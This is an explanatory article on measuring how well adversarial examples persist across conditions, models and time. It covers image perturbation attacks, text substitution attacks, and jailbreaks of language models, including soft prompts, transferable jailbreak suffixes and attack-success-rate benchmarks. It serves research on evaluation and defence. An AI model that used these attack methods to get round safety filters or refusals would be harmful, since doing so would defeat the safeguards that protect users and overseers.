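# Persistence of adversarial examples under deployment conditions, and how to measure it

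## What adversarial examples are and what it means for one to persist

An adversarial example is an input that someone deliberately designs, usually by altering an ordinary one, to make a machine-learning model err. The input may be a photograph, a printed patch on an object, a sound recording or a piece of text, and the model may be anything from a spam filter to a chatbot. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology guide of the US standards agency NIST, traces such attacks on spam filters back to 2004. Christian Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in a 2013 paper on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one class from a fixed list.

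Adversarial examples matter for security partly because an attacker can reuse them. Goodfellow (2018) points out in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* that an attacker needs to find only one input that the model gets wrong and can then submit it repeatedly. The harm depends on whether the mistake recurs under different lighting, on a different model or at a later date.

### An image case and a text case

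In the best-known image case, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the classifier GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The two pictures look the same to a person.

The attacker computes the pattern from the model itself. Every classifier has a loss, a number that grows as its answer moves away from the right one. The gradient of that loss gives, for each pixel value, the direction (up or down) in which a small change makes the loss larger. The attacker pushes every value by the same small amount in its harmful direction:

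$$\eta = \epsilon \,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's learned parameters, $J$ the loss, $\eta$ the pattern added to the picture and $\epsilon$ the size of that change. For the panda, $\epsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest change an 8-bit image file can record.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy use a linear model to explain why such a small push can have an effect. A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. With $n$ input values and weights of average size $m$, pushing every value by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction shifts the sum by $\epsilon m n$. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so pushing each one by 0.007 shifts the sum by roughly 1,054 times the average weight size. The researchers argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for small pushes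 to add up in the same way.

A word can't be changed by a tiny numerical amount, as a pixel can, so text attacks work by substitution. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin et al., 2019) introduced TextFooler, a program that attacks text classifiers, such as one that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. It ranks the words in a text by importance, deleting each in turn and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. Starting with the most important word, it tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each, discarding any that have a different part of speech or change the sentence's meaning too much. It stops when the label changes. If "tedious" contributes most to a review's negative label, the program might try "tiresome" or "laborious" until the classifier labels the review positive, though a human reader would still consider it negative.

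In both cases the attacker slightly changes an ordinary input and the change causes a mistake, but the definition should require neither the slight change nor the mistake. Goodfellow counts a photograph he took of an apple in a mesh bag, because he went looking for a setting that would confuse the classifier. He also says that the attacker only has to intend the mistake. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) adopts the same broad definition, arguing that what matters is that an adversary supplied the input. But *SoK* (2024), which sets out formal definitions for the field, reserves the term for inputs that succeed in causing a mistake, and the NIST glossary does much the same.

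Measuring persistence requires the broad definition, under which an input can be an adversarial example whether or not it fools the model. If success were required, a sticker that fooled a camera at two metres but failed at twenty would no longer count as an adversarial example at twenty, and adversarial examples would have a 100% success rate by definition.

### What the attacker can see

White-box access means the attacker can see the model's internals. The panda attack needs this access because it uses the gradient, which depends on the parameters. Black-box access means the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Some services return a confidence score with each answer, while others return only the answer. An attacker who knows the model's design but not its parameters has what the literature calls gray-box access. Goodfellow complains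 that authors use "black box" inconsistently and asks them to specify exactly what access they allow, a statement that readers of any test should look for.

An attacker without white-box access to the target can still use white-box methods on a surrogate model (some authors write "substitute"), which is a model the attacker holds and uses to make attacks on another model. The attacker can train the surrogate on their own data, or send many inputs to the target and train the surrogate to imitate its answers. The attacker then computes an adversarial example on the surrogate and submits it to the target. An attack transfers when it succeeds on a model other than the one used to make it.

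### How much the attacker may change

A perturbation budget, $\epsilon$, limits how much an attacker can change an input. For images, it usually limits the change to any one pixel value, often to 8/255 of the full range. The *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), which documents a widely used attack toolkit, notes that a larger $\epsilon$ makes an error more likely but also makes the change easier for a person to notice.

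In Goodfellow's account, the budget keeps each change small enough that the original label still holds. The tester then knows the right answer for each altered picture without having people label them all, which is slow. Many people think the budget is meant to make the change invisible, but on Goodfellow's reasoning it should be as large as it can be without changing what the picture shows.

For text, by contrast, Jin and colleagues set a minimum similarity between the altered and the original sentence, so a higher threshold means a stricter budget. Printed attacks get a looser limit. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, a survey of over 100 studies, that printing and photographing tend to destroy faint patterns, so most attackers switch to visible patches and try to keep them inconspicuous.

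Jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to answer a request it would normally refuse, usually have no perturbation budget. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that attacks on an image classifier need one because replacing a cat photo with a dog photo changes the correct answer, whereas a harmful answer from a chatbot is a failure whatever the prompt was. Some rule about which prompts count is still necessary, because otherwise asking the model to repeat a harmful passage already in the prompt would be a jailbreak.

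A conspicuous patch may survive rain when a faint pattern does not, but the two attacks were made under different limits on how the attacker could change the input. A persistence figure is therefore hard to compare with others unless it is reported with its perturbation budget.

### Counting successes

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts, or of attacked goals, that count as successes under a stated rule, which has several parts.

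Whether an adversarial example succeeds depends partly on the attacker's aim. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a particular wrong answer. In Goodfellow's example, a person trying to get past a face-recognition system into a secure building gains nothing if the system mistakes them for someone else without access.

Another is the judge, meaning the rule, classifier or model that decides whether a response counts as a successful attack. Chatbot evaluations need one because a response's harmfulness can't be checked against a known label, as an image classification can. *JailBound* (2026), a jailbreak evaluation, uses a judge that scores each response from 0 to 1 for unsafe content and counts scores of 0.5 or above as successes.

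The ASR also depends on whether the tester counts goals or responses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, describe a common version that counts goals, where a forbidden request counts as broken if any of up to $K$ responses passes the judge. The *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) counts responses instead. Suppose a tester sends 20 forbidden requests, collects five responses to each, and finds exactly one harmful response per request. The ASR is 100% counted by goal and 20% counted by response. Either figure is legitimate, but a tester who switches between them across conditions will report a drop or a rise that didn't happen.

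### Persistence and retention

A condition is one setting in which someone tries the attack, such as a distance, a target model or a date. Take a fixed attack $a$, which its maker leaves unchanged while conditions vary. It can be one sticker, or a set of 50 prompts that the tester freezes together. Let $S(a,c)$ be its success rate in condition $c$, always under the same counting rule, and let $c_0$ be the condition the attacker made it for. Let $D$ be the mix of conditions that the system meets in use, with $w_c$ the share of use that falls in condition $c$, so that the shares add up to 1. Then

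$$\text{persistence}(a) = \sum_{c} w_c \, S(a,c), \qquad \text{retention}(a) = \frac{\text{persistence}(a)}{S(a,c_0)}$$

Persistence is the average success over $D$. Retention is the fraction of the original success that survives the move into use.

In an invented example, an attacker designs a sticker that works 90% of the time on a parked camera two metres away at noon. The cars that pass it have 50% of their encounters close by in daylight (80% success), 30% far off in daylight (40%) and 20% at night (10%). Persistence is 0.40 + 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.54, and retention is 0.54 / 0.90 = 0.60. For a delivery fleet with the same cameras that drives mostly at night, with shares of 10%, 20% and 70%, the sticker's persistence falls to 0.23 and its retention to about 0.26. Only $D$ differs between the two calculations, so a persistence figure means little unless the tester reports what $D$ is and where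 the shares came from.

Persistence and retention can rank attacks in opposite orders. A second sticker that works 30% of the time at noon and averages 27% in use has a retention of 0.90, compared with 0.60 for the first sticker, yet it fools half as many cameras. Persistence is the more useful measure for assessing harm, while retention shows how well laboratory results carry over to use. Retention is unreliable when $S(a,c_0)$ is small, because a few lucky successes in the denominator can then change the ratio substantially. It can exceed 1 if the attack works better in use than in the condition its maker had in mind.

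Sometimes $c_0$ is a range. In a method called expectation over transformation, for example, the attacker optimises the input over many simulated angles and viewpoints. The tester then has to use either one setting from the range or the average over the whole range as the reference, and report that choice.

An average does not show the operational envelope, which is the set of conditions in which a fixed attack succeeds. It also includes errors that the model would have made without the attack, and attack gain subtracts these.

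### Five ways a condition can change

1. The capture or processing of the input changes. Someone puts a patch on a road sign on a dry afternoon, and the next car films it at dusk through a wet windscreen.
2. A different model receives the input. A spammer words an email to get past one mail provider's filter, then sends it to customers of another provider.
3. Different software surrounds the model. A shop's chatbot runs on the same model as last week, but the shop now screens each reply for banned topics before the customer reads it.
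4. The model receives a different context. A user takes a prompt that worked in an empty chat and pastes it into an airline's assistant, where the airline has added a system prompt (standing instructions placed ahead of the user's text) that limits the conversation to bookings.
5. The attempt happens at another time. A student copies a jailbreak from a forum post written in spring and tries it in autumn.

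Wang and colleagues describe the change of capture with a formula in which the model receives the image $x + \mathcal{R}(\mathcal{M}(\delta), c)$. Here $\delta$ is the attacker's pattern, $\mathcal{M}$ is the making of the physical object, $\mathcal{R}$ is the camera's recording of it and $c$ is the surrounding condition. The pattern can lose detail to the printer and paper, and again to the camera, light, angle and distance. Wang and colleagues use "robustness" for "the degree of retaining the attacking ability" under such noise, which is close to retention for this one kind of change. Changing the model also has its own term, transfer, which is $S(a,c)$ with a new model as the condition.

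Time differs from the other conditions in the list because it matters only through changes that the tester cannot see. Rando and colleagues note that companies update many language models silently and wrap them in additional processing steps, so researchers cannot confirm whether a behaviour persists from one version to the next. The student's autumn attempt may face a new model, a new filter and a new system prompt together. The date matters much less if the tester can fix the model version. Otherwise, the tester should record the date as part of the condition, like a distance or a camera type.

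### Whether this attack still works, and whether the system can still be attacked

Persistence, as defined here, is whether one particular attack, such as a sticker or a prompt, still works. People often mistake it for a measure of the whole system's robustness. For example, if a provider blocks the exact wording of a known jailbreak, that prompt's success rate drops to zero the same day, but a user who rewords two sentences may still get through.

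If a fixed attack succeeds in some condition, an attacker can break the system in that condition, but if it fails, the tester learns little about whether other attacks would work. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) made this point about early defences, which could block one kind of attack but leave another opening for an attacker who knew about the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) makes the same point about language models: testing only against fixed attacks makes a robust defence look easier to build than it is. To find out whether the system can still be attacked, the tester needs an adaptive attack, one that the attacker remakes with knowledge of the defence or condition it faces.

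Goodfellow describes the difference as a matter of who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender can train on the attacks and usually wins, but defence becomes extremely difficult when the defender moves first and the attacker can respond. Testing last year's prompts on this year's model has the attacker move first, so the result overstates how robust the model is to an attacker who can respond to it.

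The opposite confusion also occurs. A team that rebuilds its attack every month and reports a steady 70% success rate has shown that the system remains vulnerable, but not that any single attack lasted longer than a month. A city deciding whether to send crews to remove stickers already on its road signs needs to know how long those stickers will keep working, while a company deciding whether to launch a product needs to know what an attacker could do with a new attack.

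## Diagnosing why an attack stops working

When a fixed attack fails in a new condition, the tester has to find out why before judging the risk. Suppose an attacker designs a patch against one vendor's image classifier, and it fails on another vendor's camera. If the patch relied on a chance feature of the first classifier, it poses little risk to the second vendor. But if the patch was barely strong enough to fool the first classifier, the attacker can soon print a stronger one.

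There are three main explanations, and more than one can apply to the same failure:

- Model quirk: the attack exploits a peculiarity of one trained model, which a second training run on the same data would not reproduce.
- Shared pattern: the attack exploits a pattern in the data that other models also learn, so it fails only on models that have not learned the pattern or have learned to ignore it.
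- Thin margin: the attacker optimised for one exact condition and the attack barely succeeds there, so a small loss of strength undoes it.

A tester can separate the possible causes of an attack's failure by changing one thing at a time. A model retrained on the same data is useful for this because neural networks start training from random weights, so each run produces a different model.

| Explanation | Original model, slightly different condition | Retrained copy, original condition | Stronger version of the attack where it failed |
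|---|---|---|---|
| Model quirk | Works | Fails | Still fails |
| Shared pattern | Works | Works | Fails if the model lacks the pattern |
| Thin margin | Fails | Often fails | Works |

Only someone with the training data can retrain a copy of a commercial model. An outside tester can instead train several surrogates from different random starts, make the attack on one and try it on the others. If it fails on all the others, it probably failed on the commercial model because it relies on a quirk of the surrogate it was made on.

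### A worked linear example

Suppose two classifiers, A and B, each multiply 100 features by weights of +1 or −1 and add up the results. A positive score means one class and a negative score means the other. The weights of A and B have the same sign on 60 features and opposite signs on the other 40. One input scores 5 on both classifiers, so its margin is 5, meaning the answer flips if the score falls by more than that.

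The attacker can see A and changes every feature by 0.1 in the direction that lowers A's score. A's score falls by 100 × 0.1 = 10, from 5 to −5, and its answer flips. On B, the 60 features with matching signs lower the score by 6 and the other 40 raise it by 4. B's score falls by only 2, to 3, and its answer stays the same.

If the weights agree on $q$ features and the attacker changes each feature by $\epsilon$, B's score falls by

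$$\epsilon\,(2q - 100)$$

With $q = 60$ this is $20\epsilon$, so B flips only when $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.25. A flips as soon as $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.05.

Changing $q$ affects how much of what the attack exploits in A is also present in B. If the two sets of weights agreed on 80 features, the original change of 0.1 would lower B's score by 6 and flip its prediction. If they agreed only by chance, on about 50, B's score would hardly move however large the change. At 60, most of what the attack exploits is peculiar to A, but a large enough change can still flip B's prediction through the small part they share.

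If the classifier is still A but a camera records only a fraction $k$ of the change, A's score falls by $10k$, so the attack survives only if the camera keeps more than half of the change. An attacker looking for the smallest change that works might have stopped at 0.051, and that attack fails if the camera loses more than about 2% of the change. A change of 0.25 would still work after a loss of almost 80%. An attacker can also prepare for such losses with expectation over transformation.

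If a tester shows B the 0.1 attack through a camera that keeps 40% of the change, the attack fails because of both the camera and the switch from A to B, and the tester cannot separate the two causes from that result alone. Separating them requires testing the attack on A with the camera and on B without it. Real networks are only roughly linear, and only for small changes, so these numbers do not apply to them, though the same tests still work.

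### What overfits in each case

People often say that an attack which fails to persist has "overfitted", meaning that it matches the particulars of a sample so closely that it performs worse on new cases. The attacker fits the input itself (the pixels of a patch, the words of a prompt), and the sample is the models and conditions they optimised against.

An attack that relies on a model quirk has overfitted to its surrogate model. A thin-margin attack has overfitted to its condition if its design depends on details of that condition. For example, a patch's fine stripes might line up with the camera's pixels at exactly two metres. A patch that is merely too faint is a milder case, since the same design works again when printed with more contrast. An attack on a shared pattern has not overfitted, so when it fails the tester should look at what is different about the target.

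"Robust overfitting" is a fault in a defended model, though it sounds like the same thing. Adversarial training hardens a classifier by training it on attacked images with their correct labels. Rice, Wong and Kolter (*Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, 2020) trained classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and tracked the error on attacked test images during training. They used projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small gradient steps and pulls the result back inside the perturbation budget after each one.

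Error on attacked CIFAR-10 test images fell to 43.2% partway through training, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, even as the model kept improving on attacked training images. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, further training of an already hardened model raised the error from 62.7% to 85.5%. Error on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images barely moved (13.9% against 13.4%), so a developer who watched only ordinary accuracy would have missed the increase. Stopping training early avoids most of the increase. With 1,000 training images held back to choose the stopping point, a smaller network ended at 46.9%, against 46.7% at its best.

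The model in these experiments shows robust overfitting. It fits its training images too closely and then does worse on new images under the same attack it trained against. Rice and colleagues distinguish this from "catastrophic overfitting", in which a model fits a weak training attack too closely and then fails against a stronger one. Some descriptions confuse the two. A stronger attack reveals catastrophic overfitting even on the training images, whereas robust overfitting shows up only on new images.

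PGD computes a new perturbation for each image and each version of the model, so these figures describe an adaptive attack, not the persistence of a fixed one. They still matter for comparing two versions of a defended model, since attacks may succeed more often on the later version simply because the developer trained it for longer.

### Evidence that models learn the same fragile patterns

The idea of a shared pattern needs evidence, because one might expect a faint, meaningless-looking change to exploit nothing but quirks. The best-known evidence comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, such as how furry a picture looks. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

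$$\mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad \text{for some } \rho > 0$$

It is robust if it still agrees, by some positive amount $\gamma$, after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed change $\delta$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma$$

A "non-robust" feature helps a classifier label ordinary pictures, but a small change to the picture can make the feature indicate the wrong class. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

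To find out whether adversarial changes contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks mislabelled:

1. They took a training picture, say of a dog, and chose another class at random, say "cat".
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labelled it "cat".
3. They stored the altered picture under the label "cat", although a person would still see a dog.
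4. After doing this for the whole training set, they trained a new classifier on it and tested that classifier on untouched test pictures with their correct labels.

The new classifier got 63.3% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures right, compared with 95.3% after ordinary training and about 10% for guessing. On a restricted version of ImageNet it got 87.9%, compared with 96.6% after ordinary training. If the alterations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new one should have learned nothing useful about real pictures.

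When the new class is chosen at random, the alteration can carry a little ordinary, visible information about that class, and a classifier could learn from this instead of from fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up by Gabriel Goh that found a small effect of this kind. They also ran a harder version in which the new class followed a fixed rule, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "cat". A classifier that learned from visible shapes would then mistake real dogs for cats. Accuracy was lower, at 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on restricted ImageNet, but it was still far above chance on CIFAR-10 and is hard to explain without fragile patterns that hold across the data.

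A companion experiment removed the fragile patterns. The researchers rebuilt each training picture to keep only what an adversarially trained model responds to, then trained a new classifier on these pictures in the ordinary way. It resisted attacks fairly well, though its training had included none. When they rebuilt the pictures from an ordinary model's responses instead, the new classifier was accurate but had almost no resistance. An attack on a shared pattern can therefore fail because the target's developer trained it to ignore that pattern, even though the attack would still work on retrained copies of the original model.

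The same team linked shared patterns to transfer. They trained five network designs on the fixed-rule set, which they had made with one network. That network's adversarial examples succeeded most often on the designs that learned most from the set. Five designs is a small sample, but the result is what the explanation predicts.

Some adversarial examples exploit quirks of a particular model rather than features of the data. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes designed not to transfer, and found that a classifier trained on them learns nothing that generalises. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and do not claim that every adversarial example relies on features of the data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes their larger conclusion. The relabelling experiment shows that shared patterns are common enough for a tester to take seriously, but it does not show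 which explanation fits a particular patch.

### What makes an attack carry over to another model

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, turned the reasoning of the linear example into a formula for models in general. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the input, and $\hat g$ the same gradient for the surrogate. An attacker who may change the input by a total length of $\epsilon$ moves along $\hat g$. For small changes, the target's loss then rises by about

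$$\Delta \ell = \epsilon \, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\lVert \hat g \rVert} = \epsilon \, \lVert g \rVert \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker has $\hat g = g$, so $\cos\theta = 1$ and the rise is as large as it can be.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify. The size of the target's gradient, $\lVert g \rVert$, measures how sensitive the target is to any well-aimed change. In the linear example, if B's weights were +3 or −3 and its margin were still 5, the same attack would lower its score by 6 and flip it. The alignment, $\cos\theta$, measures how well the attack direction chosen on the surrogate suits the target. The alignment between A and B is (60 − 40)/100 = 0.2, which is why B's score fell by a fifth as much as A's.

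The remaining factor is how much the surrogate's loss changes after retraining on a fresh sample of the same kind of data. This measures the model quirk, because if the loss changes a lot, the attack may exploit a weakness that exists only in one training run.

They tested these factors on pictures of handwritten 8s and 9s and on malicious and legitimate Android apps. For the digits, they trained the targets on 5,900 pictures and the surrogates on a different 5,900, and repeated everything ten times. For each type of classifier, they trained a complex version and a simpler one with similar accuracy, penalising complexity more heavily in the simpler one.

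The simpler versions had smaller gradients and resisted white-box attacks better. Attacks made on them also transferred more often on average, even when the surrogate had only 20% of its training data. A simple model has fewer quirks for an attack to overfit. Gradient alignment also correlated with how much of the white-box damage remained when the attack was used on another model.

A tester who owns both models can compute the alignment quickly, without running an attack, but an attacker without access to the target cannot. Low alignment suggests that the attack relies on something specific to the surrogate. If alignment is high and the attack still fails, the likelier causes are that the target has small gradients or that the attack only barely fools the surrogate. Gradient sizes are comparable only between models of the same type. In the digit experiment, one logistic classifier had the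 largest gradients but was not the easiest model to attack.

Margin also affects transfer. An input that barely crosses the surrogate's decision boundary may not cross the target's, because the two boundaries rarely match exactly. Some attackers stop at the first change that causes a mistake, whereas Demontis and colleagues pushed each input as far as the budget allowed. When a thin-margin attack fails to transfer, it can look as if it relied on a quirk of the surrogate, and only a stronger version of the attack can show whether the cause was the quirk or the small margin.

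An attack can also transfer even when the two models share no pattern. Random forests, classifiers that combine many decision trees, were easy to fool with digit attacks made on other models. One tree called a picture an 8 whenever a certain pixel was brighter than 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack changed nearly every pixel a little, it was bound to cross some threshold like this one. In the malware test, where attackers could alter only a few features, the same type of classifier was much harder to fool. A sensible control is to add random noise of the same size as the attack. If the noise does as much damage, the target is fragile, and the attack's success is weak evidence that the two models share a pattern.

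All these classifiers were small and binary, so the formula is better supported than any particular ranking of surrogates. The formula also assumes that the attacker changes the input and that both models receive it in the same form.

### Attacks on inputs and attacks on internal representations

An attacker with white-box access can change a model's internal representations directly, without changing its input. These representations are long lists of numbers that the model computes from the input and passes to later layers. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that attacks on inputs can transfer between models, but attacks on representations do not unless the models arrange their representations in nearly the same way.

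Their proof compares two networks that give the same output for every input. The first computes a representation $\phi(x)$ and applies weights $w$, so its output is $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$. The second uses an invertible matrix $Q$ to arrange the same information differently, with representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and weights $Q^{T}w$. The outputs match because $Q$ and $Q^{-1}$ cancel when the weights are applied.

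The two networks agree on every input, including altered ones, so an attack on the input produces the same wrong answer in both and transfers perfectly. If the attacker instead adds $\delta$ to the representation, the first network's output shifts by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot (Q\delta)$. The harm is equal only when these shifts are equal, and there is no reason to expect that for an arbitrary $Q$.

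Two networks can compute the same function but respond differently to the same change in their internal values. Suppose one network stores $(a, b)$ and outputs $3a - b$, while another stores $(b, a)$ and uses weights $(-1, 3)$ to produce the same output. Adding 1 to the first stored value raises the first network's output by 3 and lowers the second's by 1.

The mismatch gets worse as the number of internal values, $H$, grows. If $Q$ is a random rotation and the attacker uses the best attack on the first network, the average harm to the second network is zero, and half the time the attack pushes it in the opposite direction. The typical size of the effect is about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ of the original, or roughly 2.5% for 1,000 internal values.

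The half of the proof about inputs is true almost by definition, since two networks that compute the same function make the same mistakes. Separately trained models do not compute the same function, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation. Their case for real models therefore depends on experiments.

The image experiment used ten classifiers of the same design, trained on CIFAR-10 to about 95% accuracy and differing only in random seed. Each attack was a single change meant to push 20 pictures of one class into another. Changes to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on classifiers not used to make them. Changes to internal layers worked on the attacked classifiers but mostly failed on the others, with a little transfer at the first layer, where the representations may not yet have diverged much. A larger budget made the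 attacks stronger on the attacked classifiers without improving transfer, as in the linear example when the weights agree only by chance.

The language-model experiment used soft prompts, which are sets of numbers that the attacker feeds directly into the model in place of words. Soft prompts that jailbroke one model had almost no effect on others with representations of the same length. This evidence is weaker than the image result because the strength of the soft prompts varied a lot between repeated runs, even on the source model, and the comparison with text jailbreaks relies on an earlier team's experiments.

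The third experiment examined why text jailbreaks often transfer between language models, while two earlier studies had found that image jailbreaks hardly transfer between vision-language models, which accept pictures as well as text. Many vision-language models consist of an image encoder, a language model and a small adapter that translates pictures into the language model's internal representations. Gupta and colleagues argue that image jailbreaks transfer poorly because a picture reaches the language model as a change to these representations, and each adapter translates pictures differently.

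To test text attacks, they optimised a string of text on two vision-language models at a time and tried it on 14 others without any picture. The success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% across the new models, and was often higher on those that shared an underlying language model with the models used for optimisation. Attacks on inputs can therefore transfer, but a tester cannot assume that a given one will.

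Representation attacks did transfer when the models were close relatives. The researchers fine-tuned one Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved it at several stages, which gave them 13 variants including the original. Soft prompts made on one variant worked on many of the others, often as well as on the one they were made on. The average cosine similarity of the models' representations, which compares their values directly, was above 0.9 between variants and below 0.05 between independently developed models.

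They also used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each model groups a set of prompts. CKA was above 0.99 between the variants, but it was just as high for some independent pairs. CKA ignores rotations, and in the proof a rotation makes a representation attack fail, so a high CKA score is not a reason to expect such an attack to transfer.

Image attacks also transferred to other models when the researchers bypassed the adapter by altering its output directly, optimising it against the language model alone. This suggests that the adapter is the source of the mismatch. The researchers tested only models built with adapters, so the explanation may not extend to models that process images and text together from the start.

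Diagnosing a failed attack therefore also requires knowing whether the attacker changed the text or the model's internal representations. If a soft prompt fails on a new model, the cause is probably that the new model's internal representations are arranged differently, and the failure is almost no evidence about whether a text jailbreak would work there. If the new model is a fine-tuned version of the old one, even a soft prompt should carry over.

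Text attacks may also transfer better between models with similar internals, though the evidence is mixed. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein et al., 2026) compared the CKA scores of language models with how often jailbreak suffixes (strings added to the end of a request) transferred between them. The rank correlation between similarity and transfer was 0.91 within a family of related models, but −0.34 between families. Related models also tend to share training data and design, so the correlation within families does not establish that similar internals cause the transfer.

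The same team then trained models to move their representations of harmful requests away from those of another model, and the success rate of transferred attacks on Mistral fell from 36% to 1.1%. But the training also pushed the model towards refusing. When the team removed the part that moved the representations apart, transferred attacks still failed, but the model refused many more harmless requests. The defence may therefore work for reasons that have little to do with how similar the models' representations are.

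Wertheizer and colleagues found that heavily and lightly optimised jailbreak suffixes carried over to new requests at comparable rates. This is evidence against the idea that heavy optimisation ties a jailbreak to the request it was made for. They did not change the model, so the finding leaves open whether heavy optimisation ties a prompt to one model.

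## Choosing the attacker and the conditions to test

A patch's failure on a second vendor's camera matters only if someone has a reason to attack that camera, and that person might not use a patch. Before running any test, the tester should therefore write a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, what they can see, how often they can try, what resources each attempt takes, and whether the attacker or the defender acts last.

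### Writing down the attacker

The attacker's goal determines how much of the input they can change. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Justin Gilmer and colleagues describe someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past a program that compares streams with the original. Viewers put up with odd cropping, so the attacker can alter the video heavily as long as the fight stays watchable. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement but can write the email from scratch, and a thief can hold anything up to a stolen phone's face-recognition camera. None of these attackers has to start from an input the tester picks, which most laboratory tests require.

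"Black-box" is too coarse a description of an attacker's access. *SoK* divides access by whether the attacker can query the target while making the attack, whether the target returns only a label or also confidence scores, and which models and data the attacker already has. Some deployed systems give the attacker even less than a label. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, call a system "invisible" if ordinary users get late or unclear feedback and may not know that a model was used to evaluate them. A spammer facing such a system can't easily tell which of two drafts did better.

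The number of tries an attacker gets depends on when somebody stops them. A social media site might ban a user the first time they upload a prohibited picture. At Facebook, according to Apruzzese and colleagues, the first layers of the spam defence are meant to block attacks at scale, including repeated queries, and few events reach the deep-learning layer at the bottom. But an attacker may need only a few tries. When Gilmer and colleagues drew lines at random angles across handwritten digits, the median number of queries before a hardened classifier made a mistake was six.

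Researchers tend to measure an attacker's effort in queries, which can be misleading. In a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team submitted first and the winners last. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that time matters more than queries. Yet of the 88 papers on attacks and defences that they reviewed, only three gave a cost in money and none counted human labour. A tester can record the hours and skills that an attack takes and compare them with the easiest other way to reach the same goal.

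Which side moves last matters because a defender who can train on the attacks has a large advantage. In spam filtering, both sides keep adapting, so the threat model should include how fast each can respond.

### What small-perturbation tests miss

Researchers often motivate small-perturbation tests with an attacker who subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars misread it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could knock the sign over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car has to cope with missing ones. They looked for a real product whose attacker would need a change that nobody could notice, and by 2018 they had found none.

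They also tested the best digit classifier of the time, which its developers had hardened against small changes to every pixel. Altering only the background left each digit readable but reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0%. The changes were far outside the usual perturbation budget, so the standard test would have excluded them.

An even simpler attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many of the defences that Gilmer and colleagues reviewed raise the error rate on ordinary pictures, which makes this attack easier.

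A security company gave Apruzzese and colleagues about 9,000 phishing pages from July 2022 that its detector was uncertain about. The vast majority were unlike anything in the training data. In a small subset of the rest, the phishers had used decades-old tricks and showed no sign of having used gradients.

This evidence would miss any page that an attacker had optimised until the detector confidently passed it, because the pages came from one company's pile of uncertain cases. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that they cannot prove real attackers never compute gradients. For network intrusion detection, the argument also rests on access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders are not supposed to be able to query these systems, and describes blind changes, which need no queries or knowledge of the model, as the practical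 attack.

### What worst-case tests are still good for

A worst-case test gives the attacker full access and searches for the most damaging change within a budget. If the search fools a classifier on 40% of pictures, the strongest attacker within that budget can fool it on at least 40%. If the search missed little, weaker attackers under the same budget can fool it on at most roughly 40%. A tester who doesn't know who will attack can use that ceiling, but it doesn't apply to attackers who exceed the budget.

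Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagrees with part of their argument in the same paper. He thinks the number of errors a model makes matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. A gradient attack finds such errors reliably.

Worst-case tests also allow a fair comparison between defences, as long as the tester sets the result against the cost on ordinary inputs. Suppose a defence raises the error rate on ordinary pictures from $u$ to $d$ and lowers it on attacked pictures from $u'$ to $d'$. If a share $p$ of all pictures are attacks, the defence reduces total errors when

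$$p > \frac{d-u}{(d-u)+(u'-d')}$$

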